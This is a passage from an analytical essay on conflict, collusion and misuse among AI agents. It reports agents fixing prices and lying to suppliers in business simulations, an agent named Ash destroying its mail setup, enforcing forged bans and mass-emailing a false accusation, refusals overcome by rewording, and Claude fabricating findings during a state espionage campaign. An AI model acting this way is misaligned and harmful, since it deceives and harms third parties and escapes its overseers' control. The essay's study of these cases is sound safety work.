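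Suspicion and trust are hard to adjust separately. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the model, but it could have caught the liar by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. So some agents may mistake an accident for sabotage and still believe a liar. Telling such an agent to trust others more might prevent a conflict but also make the agent easier to deceive.

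Twelve days after the report on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs published *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which calls Fable 5, the next model tested, a partial step back. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In further business simulations, it joined price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

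Fable 5's reasoning was inconsistent. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Both Claude models often recognised that they were in a simulation, where no customer would pay the inflated prices, so they may behave differently in a real market. But an agent can be wrong about what is simulated, as Mythos 5 was about the maintainer.

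Ruthless tactics didn't reliably win. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed cartels, and it finished behind both competitors, one of which, GPT-5.5, never accepted a proposal. But GPT-5.6 Sol won a round on 24 July after breaking a price agreement it had proposed. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

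TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) ranks Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that appears to be its score from the single-player game. Sol's lead was small, and one round isn't enough evidence that the betrayal caused it.

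The vending machine case also shows that whether retaliation and forgiveness are good or bad depends on who benefits. When Opus 4.8 threatened a price war, it was punishing a defection to restore cooperation, as tit-for-tat does. But the cooperation was a cartel that harmed customers. A more forgiving cartel would be worse for them because it would survive occasional broken promises.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

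*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a way that harms somebody else. Anderson uses the same terms to describe what different kinds of training might encourage.

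When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together, the agents did not attack each other, but they often miscoordinated, and the games were bad. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests when running on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 on Opus 4.6, but few were merged, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

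A test with a shared job queue is harder to classify. The system could handle only a limited number of jobs, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the queue with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. This would have looked like an attack to the person responsible for the queue. It was partly a conflict, because the agents were competing for scarce slots, but none of them needed to wish another agent harm.

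The turf war was a conflict by this definition, since the agents had incompatible orders. In a real company, it might have started as miscoordination, if three managers who all wanted a faster program had each picked a language without telling the others. Some of its endings also came close to collusion, because the agents that held a contest among themselves cooperated well, possibly at the expense of two operators. The agents at Hugging Face had also cooperated, against the company whose servers they broke into.

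The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can encourage another. Agents that get in each other's way usually need a better way to communicate, and Anthropic suggests a central forum where they can agree on common rules. But communication also helped agents fix prices in a game Anthropic ran, in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

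Removing the channel didn't solve the problem either, because the agents watched one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

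## Agents among people and other agents: a live laboratory and Moltbook

Anthropic set off the turf war among its three agents by giving them incompatible orders. An agent with its own email and chat accounts can receive incompatible requests in ordinary use, because anyone who can reach it can ask it for something. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how six OpenClaw agents handled this situation.

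Each of the six agents had an email account, a place on a Discord chat server, a memory it could edit and a virtual machine where it could run commands. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven case studies, plus five attempts that the agents mostly resisted.

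The set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let an agent serve several people at once or let untrusted people reach it directly through a channel like Discord. The researchers set out to show that certain failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. The cases therefore show what a careless operator risks. Such operators do exist, since MJ Rathbun's operator told it to answer strangers' comments on GitHub, and it did.

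### A secret, an apology and a false alarm

The most instructive cases all involve one agent, Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris.

Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, but then mentioned on Discord that the secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail. When she kept asking, it suggested resetting its entire email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked her to confirm. She confirmed twice, and Ash wiped its own mail program. Chris complained that Ash had broken it, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

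Ash later described the affair on Moltbook. The next day, acquaintances told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for "credential theft". Ash had bungled a favour for the password's owner. The other agent had no stake in the matter but recorded the mistake as a crime, which is another case of hostile attribution.

In another case, a researcher called Alex used guilt. Ash had published a report that named six researchers without their consent, and Alex told it he was extremely upset. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. He rejected each offer, and Ash kept making bigger ones. It deleted the researchers' names from its memory, showed him what it had removed and agreed to leave the server, but refused to delete its entire memory file. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered whenever somebody new wrote to it.

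After more than an hour, Chris ended this by telling Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out whoever wanted it gone, which was practically an invitation to expel Alex. Ash replied only that it would stay.

Ash was less restrained in a third case. A researcher called Negev persuaded it to write a "constitution" for the server with him and to keep a link to the document in its memory. Negev could still edit the document, so he added a table of banned members with invented offences. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed several people, including Natalie. He also added a "security test day" on which Ash was to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and Ash sent manipulative emails to Flux, another of Chris's agents. Ash refused such instructions about half the time, but this offered little protection because Negev reworded them after each refusal until it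 complied.

The most serious case came after the two weeks were over. Earlier, a researcher had changed their display name to "Chris" in an existing channel, and Ash had noticed that the user ID didn't match. When the researcher tried again in a new private channel, Ash had no record of the first attempt and accepted the name. Natalie used this trick to pose as Chris and tell Ash that someone named Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and that it should warn everybody it could.

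Ash took an impostor's word that someone was planning violence and, within minutes, emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and others without checking it. The session log lists at least 52 agents contacted. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, which had temporarily suspended its account for unrelated reasons. Several people who received the message wrote to ask about it. The name in the accusation is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so no living person was harmed. With a real name, the same message would have been a mass accusation against a real person.

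### Authority, truth and proportion

In each of these cases, the agent acted on a quarrel that a person had brought to it. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agents tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". Three weaknesses explain most of this behavior.

The first is about authority. An OpenClaw agent's instructions name its operator, but the operator's orders, a stranger's email and a document on the web all reach the model as text, so it has to infer who is entitled to give orders. An operator can reduce the problem by writing a fixed user ID into the agent's instructions. That would have stopped the fake Chris, but not Alex, who never pretended to be anyone else.

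Getting agents to recognize false claims is harder, because they often can't independently check what people tell them. Doug and Mira seemed to do better. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their operator, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents refused to believe it and congratulated each other on catching the trick. But they had checked by asking Andy's Discord account, which the email said was stolen, so the same check would have misled them if the email had been true.

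Ash lacked a sense of proportion with both the secret and the apology. Natalie could have changed the password, and Alex could have had his name removed from one post. But Ash couldn't tell when it had done enough, so each complaint led it to offer something larger. Shapira and colleagues suspect this comes from training models to be helpful and to respond to distress. If so, the same training that makes an agent pleasant to its operator also makes it easy for an angry stranger to recruit.

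The same weaknesses affect what agents tell each other about people. In one exchange, Doug warned Mira, unprompted, that Natalie was using harmless research questions to work up to requests for access to their files. The warning was accurate, and Mira promised to stop complying, though the researchers found no lasting record of the promise in its memory. Ash's message about Haman Harasha was false, but it would have looked much the same to an agent receiving it, because both messages confidently described someone as dangerous. Unless somebody checks the warnings, a network of agents that shares them quickly will share libel just as quickly.

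The researchers attacked the agents in different ways, and Ash itself refused to forge an email's sender however Natalie presented the request. These cases therefore don't show that Claude agents are safe and Kimi agents aren't.

Two other findings are evidence against the idea that agents seek out conflict. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents also rarely used their scheduled wake-ups to pursue anything and usually asked for instructions, even when their operators had told them to act independently.

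The researchers also told Ash and Flux to answer each other's every message with some thoughts and a follow-up question. Based on the reply ratio, two agents that always answer should continue until something outside stops them. But Ash and Flux designed a system for coordinating agents and, after about an hour, switched off the scheduled jobs that kept the conversation going. An instruction to reply forever evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will, though an exchange of insults might not end this way.

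### How hostile Moltbook was

Moltbook offers a better view than Ash of how agents behave in a crowd, because it had tens of thousands of active accounts and almost no supervision, while Ash had twenty researchers working on it. Measurements of hostility on Moltbook vary widely, mostly because researchers counted different things.

The most alarming figure comes from *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 44,411 posts from before 1 February into five levels: safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative and malicious. The last three levels made up 66.71% of posts in the busiest hour of 31 January, which was also the worst hour and so not typical. Much of what these levels cover is not quarrelling. Only "toxic" is mainly about insults and harassment. "Manipulative" includes flattery meant to win followers, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric, and "malicious" includes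 scams, so a sermon demanding obedience and a cryptocurrency swindle would both count towards the 66.71%.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days. They found 21 expressions of pro-human sentiment for every anti-human one, which doesn't fit the headlines about a robot uprising. Of the attacks they identified, 31.9% used social engineering and only 3.7% used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. Adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones. *When Agents Talk* (2026) sorts the malicious activity on Moltbook into 74 classes and describes two dedicated spam campaigns.

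The best data on escalation come from Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026). *MoltNet* covers a month of activity by about 148,000 agents, with just over a million posts and three million comments. It used a language model to label conflict, defined narrowly as open antagonism towards another agent. Conflict was about as common in Moltbook posts as in Reddit posts, but far less common in Moltbook comments than in Reddit comments.

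Hostility tended to cluster. Hostile comments made up 3.6% of those under peaceful posts and 13.7% of those under hostile posts. The hostile share of later comments rose from 11.1% to 25.9% when the first comment was hostile. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a divisive topic would also produce hostile posts and comments without either causing the other. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to randomly assign hostile and neutral first comments to similar posts.

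Even if all of it was contagion, the figures allow a rough estimate of the reply ratio:

- The data contain about three comments per post. If a hostile post attracts the usual three and 13.7% of them are hostile, it gets about 0.4 hostile comments. A peaceful post gets about 0.1.
- Very few comments lead to further comments. In another data set from the site, analysed by Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post. The other 6.2% replied to a comment, so the average comment received about 0.06 replies.
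- If 25.9% of those replies are hostile, a hostile comment provokes fewer than 0.02 more.

A hostile post therefore led to about 1.4 hostile messages, including itself, before the exchange ended. The estimate combines two samples and assumes that hostile posts attract an ordinary number of comments. If they attracted six times as many, in line with the engagement figure from Zhang and colleagues, each would get about 2.5 hostile comments, but those comments would get almost no replies. More importantly, the estimate leaves out retaliation through new posts, such as the one MJ Rathbun published on its blog.

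Feng and colleagues conclude that agents prefer to disengage when they meet hostility. I think this credits the agents with too much restraint, because they hardly ever replied to friendly comments either, and about two thirds of posts received no comments at all. Agents that seldom reply to anyone will have few long arguments, but better agents that do follow a conversation could have more.

The agents did little to police one another. In early February, automated posts for trading a token called mbc-20 flooded the site, making up 96% of all posts on 9 February. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports almost no downvotes and no evidence of norm enforcement. Feng and colleagues take the complaints that followed as evidence that agents do enforce norms. But they found only 305 complaints, against roughly 600,000 token posts, so *Form Without Function* seems closer to the truth.

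### Whose posts these were

All these figures describe accounts, and an account on Moltbook might have been an agent acting on its own, an agent doing what a person had just told it to do, or a person. Soon after the launch, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Anyone with the right key could also post as any agent.

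Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to use the timing of posts to separate the agents' activity from people's. Moltbook agents typically checked the site every four hours or more, so an agent should post at fairly even intervals if left alone and at irregular ones if a person prompts it. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

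Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours between posts. The average is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.6, and the coefficient of variation is about 0.2. Another account posts four times in quick succession, then stops for most of a day, with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 20 and 3 hours. Its average is 5 hours, its standard deviation is about 7.6, and its coefficient is about 1.5.

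Li applied this to the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts:

| Coefficient | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Agent running by itself | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Person influencing the agent | 54.8% |

The 54.8% is a share of accounts, not of activity. It doesn't mean that people were posing as agents, because an operator who tells a real agent to post would also produce irregular gaps.

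The method can also fail to recognize agents that don't post every time they wake. If an agent posts at random on a fraction p of its wake-ups, its coefficient is √(1 − p). It has to post on more than three wake-ups in four to score below 0.5, so an agent that often finds nothing worth posting lands in the unclear group. Random skipping alone doesn't push the expected coefficient above 1, but a long interruption can. Suppose an account has 19 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length of a shutdown that hit the whole site. If the calculation includes the long gap, the coefficient is about 1.45, and a perfectly regular agent appears to be controlled by a person.

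Li used the same shutdown, which followed a security breach, to check the method. Operators had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports a link between irregular timing and an attentive operator. However, Li expected irregular accounts to differ in their content and in their owners' profiles, and neither showed a significant association with timing. Li treats these as separate dimensions of human influence, but they could equally be two checks that the method failed.

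The findings about particular episodes are more persuasive than the overall percentage. Li traced six viral phenomena, including the claims of consciousness and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts, coordinated to within a second, produced 32% of all comments. In a dispute, they would look like four separate parties even though they were probably one.

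People's involvement makes Moltbook poor evidence that agents turn hostile when left to themselves. The site could still do harm, because an agent that reads a manifesto there can't tell whether a person or another agent wrote it. MJ Rathbun's operator says the agent had spent time on Moltbook, but nobody has shown that this shaped its soul file.

### Five simulated towns

In a simulation, there is no doubt about who is posting. Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*), built five virtual towns and put ten agents in each. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened over 15 days. Agents had to keep up their energy or die, and could vote on rules, share resources and sanction one another. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing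 and burning down buildings. The researchers counted each successful use of those tools as a crime.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rose steadily throughout | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 |
| All four mixed | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 3 of 10 |

The totals for Grok and GPT-5-mini come from Gizmodo. Grok's agents all died within four days, so their total works out to more than four crimes per agent per day. GPT-5-mini's agents were peaceful but neglected to keep themselves alive. Claude's agents passed 98% of the votes they cast, a rate that Akkil and colleagues place in the "rubber-stamp" range.

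The towns had the same rules and starting conditions, so the large differences in violence probably reflect the models. The researchers ran each town several times and say the broad pattern held, though they present only one run of each. They also found that agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running the same model in single-model towns, so an agent's behavior in one group may not predict its behavior in another.

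A count of crimes doesn't show whether the violence escalated. Ten punches could be ten unprovoked attacks or one feud, and only the feud would be escalation. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town levelled off because the behaviour reached saturation or the agents developed some restraint. But seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer to commit crimes. The company has released its logs, so anyone could trace who hit whom first and work out how often a victim hit back.

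### An unwanted act of kindness

An agent can also start a quarrel while trying to be kind. In AI Village, a project anyone can watch, several agents pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer. On 25 December 2025 their goal was to do "random acts of kindness", and they decided to thank famous programmers by email.

One of the recipients was Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison went through the project's logs and found that the agent writing to Pike ran on Claude Opus 4.5. He also found that it could get a programmer's email address from GitHub by adding ".patch" to the address of a page that records a code change, and that it planned to confirm that its count of sent messages had gone from 58 to 59.

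Pike was furious, and his public response included "Just fuck you all", according to Gizmodo. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the value of watching what agents do with open-ended goals.

The email contained no threat, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to harm Pike. He was offended to get a machine-written thank-you that expressed no person's gratitude, from a sender that had tracked down his address. An agent with a grievance would need the same skills to find a stranger's address and send unsolicited abuse.

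The first hostile message in this affair came from a person, and it did not set off an escalating exchange. In a summary quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, AI Village said there were hundreds of unsolicited emails and that two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, had complained. It said the agents then turned to writing rules about consent and building a prototype where people could sign up to be thanked.

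## People who aim agents at others, and the difficulty of tracing them

Deliberate use of agents to attack people may matter more than agents that turn hostile on their own. The agent in AI Village looked up Rob Pike's address to thank him, but someone who wanted to frighten him could have given an agent the same search and a different message to send. As far as anyone knows, MJ Rathbun and the Mythos 5 agent each went after a stranger only when something blocked their tasks. A person can order an agent to attack someone who isn't in its way, and can try another model if the first refuses.

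Many people already want to harass others online. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which roughly 40% of American adults reported experiencing online harassment and 25% described it as severe. Most of the harassers did not use agents, so what matters is how much more agents would let them do.

### What a campaign costs

Suppose Tom, from the hiking forum, wants to drive Ruth out of it. He plans to research her and then send her ten personal messages a day for 30 days. Every number here is an assumption:

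| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 hours | 20 minutes to write instructions |
| 300 messages | 30 hours, at 6 minutes each | 1 hour of checking, at 2 minutes a day |
| Tom's time, at $15 an hour | $540 | $20 |
| Model fees | None | About $49 |
| Total | $540 | About $69 |

The fees are based on an assumed price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, where a token is a word or part of one. If the agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000 for the research, the research costs $11.25. If it rereads 20,000 tokens of notes before each message and writes 1,000, each message costs 12.5 cents, and 300 messages cost $37.50.

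The gap widens with more targets. Twenty campaigns by hand would take Tom 720 hours, or 18 working weeks. If he reuses his instructions and stops checking the messages, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with the agent's blog posts, running twenty campaigns with an agent would cost him $975 in fees and take the same 20 minutes.

The saving depends almost entirely on the messages being personal. If Tom pastes the same insult 300 times at ten seconds each, it takes him 50 minutes without an agent. Crude abuse never took much effort, but agents also make it easy to send abuse that fits the target. The $540 figure is also too high for a harasser who has free evenings and enjoys the work.

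### A spying campaign with ten-minute approvals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives figures for how people and an AI agent divided the work in a real espionage operation. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group aimed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

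People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote the code to exploit them. A person had to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords to go further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. Between approvals, Claude worked alone, testing which passwords opened which systems and sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one typical break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the person five to twenty minutes.

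Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That figure is little help in deciding who was responsible, because someone who spends ten minutes reading a summary and approving a break-in has still decided to break in. Claude may not have known that it was in a conflict, because the operators had told it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the spies had to check its claims. This is a serious drawback for espionage, where a false finding is worthless. A harasser has less reason to care, because a false claim can still do damage, as the invented monologue in MJ Rathbun's post did.

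### Campaigns against people

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its cases involve people as targets, through exposure, impersonation, deception or planned abuse:

| Operation | What people decided | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A site for looking up political opponents | Which movement to expose, and to publish the data | Helped break into organisations and build the search engine |
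| A cloned Iranian activist | Whom to impersonate and what line to push | Copied his style and talked to his contacts |
| A network of dating apps | To pass off software as people, for money | Ran the conversations |
| A plan against Uyghur journalists | Whom to silence | Helped plan false reports and bot attacks |

A single French-speaking hacktivist built the first of these in the spring of 2026, targeting 42 organisations in Europe, including parties, media outlets and think tanks, and getting into at least 14. From one campaign platform alone, the agents took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined such material with older leaks, including national health identifiers, and put it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with the movement. Anthropic calls it one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted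 programming used for a mass attack on privacy. It is also close to Tom's project, but with the research already done for anyone who later wants to harass these people.

The second case comes closest to an agent conducting a hostile relationship by itself. The operators had a shared agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and told it that it was now him. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, where being identified as an opponent of the government can be dangerous. The agent kept its instructions in long-term memory files and could produce content without a person directing each session. But a committee approved material, and correctors passed it up to managers. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization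 of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and thinks it was probably centrally directed, though this is unproven.

The dating apps were fraudulent, and they show how much conversation an operator can now automate. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. At one minute per message, that would have been full-time work for nearly 500 people. The operators instructed the personas never to admit to being automated. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, including where a user had disclosed a serious illness, but the model continued in character.

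The plan against the journalists, especially those at the *Uyghur Post*, involved mass complaints to platforms, a tactic Hinduja had predicted in 2023. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone carried out the plan, but in a separate case, an Iranian unit used Claude to build a bot that files mass reports on Telegram.

Refusals helped only sometimes. Claude declined to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, when naming them could have led security forces to act against them, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but in response to a later prompt it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control".

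Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. Across its cyber cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and controlled how the operations made money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. So the documented danger is mostly that one determined person can now do work that used to take a staff.

### The forecast of swarms

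A policy commentary published in *Science* in January 2026 describes a threat beyond any of these cases, the malicious swarm. According to ScienceBlog, the commentary defines this as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals in varied voices, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little supervision and can operate across platforms. Thousands of such personas could direct tailored abuse at a journalist or politician until the target leaves public life. A summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard adds that ordinary citizens might fall silent too.

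This is a forecast. The closest of the September cases was a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters, which managed about a thousand fake accounts and invented allegations against an opposition politician. Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's material reached genuine communities, and most of the content in the nine influence operations it describes drew little or no real engagement.

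That finding is less reassuring for harassment than for propaganda, which fails if the public ignores it. A harassment campaign needs only one reader, who gets a notification for every message. The agents at Hugging Face have also shown that hundreds of agents can divide up an attack among themselves, though nobody has documented a swarm doing this to a person.

### How readily models harass

Padhi and colleagues tested whether a language model would keep harassing someone throughout a conversation of up to ten turns. One agent played the harasser and another the victim, and a third model judged the messages. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial one.

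When the agent had only its role and the goal of harassing the other agent, the attack succeeded in 64% of cases with Llama and 39% with Gemini. After the researchers deliberately weakened the models' safeguards through further training, the rates rose to about 96% for Llama and 95% to 99% for Gemini. Some of the other attacks succeeded in more than 98% of cases with Gemini even without that training.

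Most of the abuse was insults and flaming (openly hostile language). In the simplest condition, Llama produced insults in 51% of cases and flaming in 39%, but sexual harassment in only 0.5%. Padhi and colleagues suspect that developers have focused on preventing the kinds of abuse that carry the greatest legal and reputational risk, and have done less to prevent ordinary nastiness.

In runs without the further training but still under other attacks, Llama's insults fell from about 41% of first turns to 13% of fifth turns, while Gemini's rose from 48% to 73%. A test of only the first message would rate the two models about equally and would not detect Gemini's increase.

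Both models are long out of date, and current ones may refuse more often. The victim was also a language model, which couldn't log off, call a friend or become afraid of new messages as a person could. The experiment therefore measures what models will write, not how the messages affect people.

*I Want to Break Free!* (2024) suggests that a role can make a model hostile without an order to be hostile. The researchers had pairs of models play a prison guard and a prisoner, and harassment appeared even when the characters were given no personality. The amount of harassment depended mainly on the guard. An operator who gives an agent a combative role may therefore get hostility without instructing it to be hostile, which is also a plausible reading of MJ Rathbun's soul file.

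### Following the trail back

Hinduja warned in his article for the Cyberbullying Research Center that targets of automated abuse would have little way to identify who was behind it. If Ruth starts receiving Tom's messages from an account she doesn't recognise, her search might go like this:

1. She looks at the account. She can see its name, its posts and perhaps a statement that it is an agent. None of this identifies Tom.
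2. She asks the forum. It holds the email address Tom registered with and the internet addresses the agent has used, but it will probably want a court order before it hands them over.
3. The email address belongs to a throwaway account, and the internet address to a rented server or a VPN, a service that hides where traffic comes from. Each company needs a further order, and each may have kept few records or be in another country.
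4. She turns to the company whose model wrote the messages. It may have the prompts and a payment record, which together would settle the matter. But Ruth can't tell from the text which company it was. If Tom switches between several, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, each has only part of the exchange.
5. She writes to the developers of the agent software. They have nothing to give her, because the software runs on Tom's own machine.

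The evidence is split between the forum and the model company. The forum can see the abusive posts, but the model company has the instructions that produced them and doesn't know where the text went. Anthropic says it can often see an influence operation while someone is still building it, but loses sight of it once it is live.

A careful operator can make every step of tracing harder. One person in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation by rotating through 29 Claude accounts. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and charge it to a customer. The keys' owners were billed for the activity, and it looked like theirs. A victim who reached step 4 could therefore accuse someone who had also been robbed. A mistaken accusation is harmful between neighbours and could be far more harmful between governments.

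An operator can also avoid relying on a model company by running an open model. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning his account did not affect it.

Investigators do trace operators, usually through mistakes the operators make. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent fake news sites to a single deployment run by a French advertising agency. The sites had once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Iranian operators who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide repeatedly told Claude where they worked. In other cases, the first lead came from OpenAI or from a group that investigates Russian influence. All of these investigators had resources that Ruth lacks, and the published cases leave out every operator who made no mistake.

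### A dog without a collar

In the MIT Technology Review article that also quoted Hinduja, the philosopher Seth Lazar compares running an agent with walking a dog in public. An owner may let a dog off the lead only if it behaves well and comes when called. By that standard, MJ Rathbun's operator was wrong to leave an unreliable agent unsupervised.

The comparison to dog owners works well for describing what operators owe other people. It works less well once harm has been done, because a dog's owner is usually nearby, while an agent's operator may be hard to find. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, says in the same article that legal rules will be of little use without a way to trace agents to the people responsible for them.

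If Tom tells an agent to spread lies about Ruth, he is in much the same legal position as if he had typed them himself, so most of the problem is tracing them to him. Cases where nobody wrote or intended the words are harder.

In American defamation law, a plaintiff generally has to show that a false statement of fact reached a third party and that the defendant was at fault. If the plaintiff is a private person, negligence can be enough, and an operator who lets an agent publish posts about named people without reading them might well be negligent. Under a rule that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials and public figures must instead prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An operator who never reads the drafts can't know that they are false, so this rule may protect careless operators better than attentive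 ones. A plaintiff's best counterargument would be that the operator had received complaints and left the agent running.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in 2025, was an early defamation case over a language model's output. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Neither reason would be much of a defense for an agent's public blog post, because readers may see no warning and may well believe what it says.

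Harassment law depends more on the defendant's state of mind. The US federal cyberstalking statute requires intent, such as intent to harass or intimidate, which an absent operator may not have. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also covers a course of conduct that the person ought to know amounts to harassment. That applies more easily to an operator who neglects an agent, although a court would still have to treat the agent's conduct as the operator's.

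Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the claim, and the defendant can still use other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

Because AB 316 also covers developers, a target who can't find the operator might sue the company that developed the model, which is easier to find. The target would then have to show which model wrote the words and what the company did wrong. If the agent switches between models, identifying the one that wrote the words could be impossible without the operator's logs.

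### Number plates for agents

One proposed remedy is to give every agent an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), led by Alan Chan with Kolt as a co-author, proposes attaching an ID to each running instance of a system, so that people who deal with it can look up relevant information. The ID need not reveal the operator's name to everyone, just as anyone can write down a car's number plate but only certain authorities can match it to an owner.

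This would let Ruth replace most of the five steps with one request. A platform could also refuse agents that have no ID, or block all the accounts of an operator whose agents had caused trouble, without learning who the operator was. Counting the parties would also be easier, because fifty accounts with one operator would no longer look like fifty people.

Tracing agents to their operators would require a register of who runs which agent. Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident whose agent collects news of arrests, or an employee who uses one to publish evidence against a company. A register that identifies them could be stolen. In the September cases, the hacktivist's search engine ran partly on leaked government and health records. Governments could also require a register and use it to find their critics. Iranian units in the same cases used Claude to build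 tools that connect phone numbers and messaging accounts to real identities.

Identifiers are also least effective against the people it is most important to trace. Tom could run an agent without one wherever platforms allowed it, have the agent pose as a human user, or steal someone else's ID, as the hacktivist stole keys. A scheme would work best on careless operators with nothing to hide. It could still be worthwhile, because MJ Rathbun's operator may have been one of them, and people whose names are on file have a reason to read their agents' drafts before they are posted.

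### House rules

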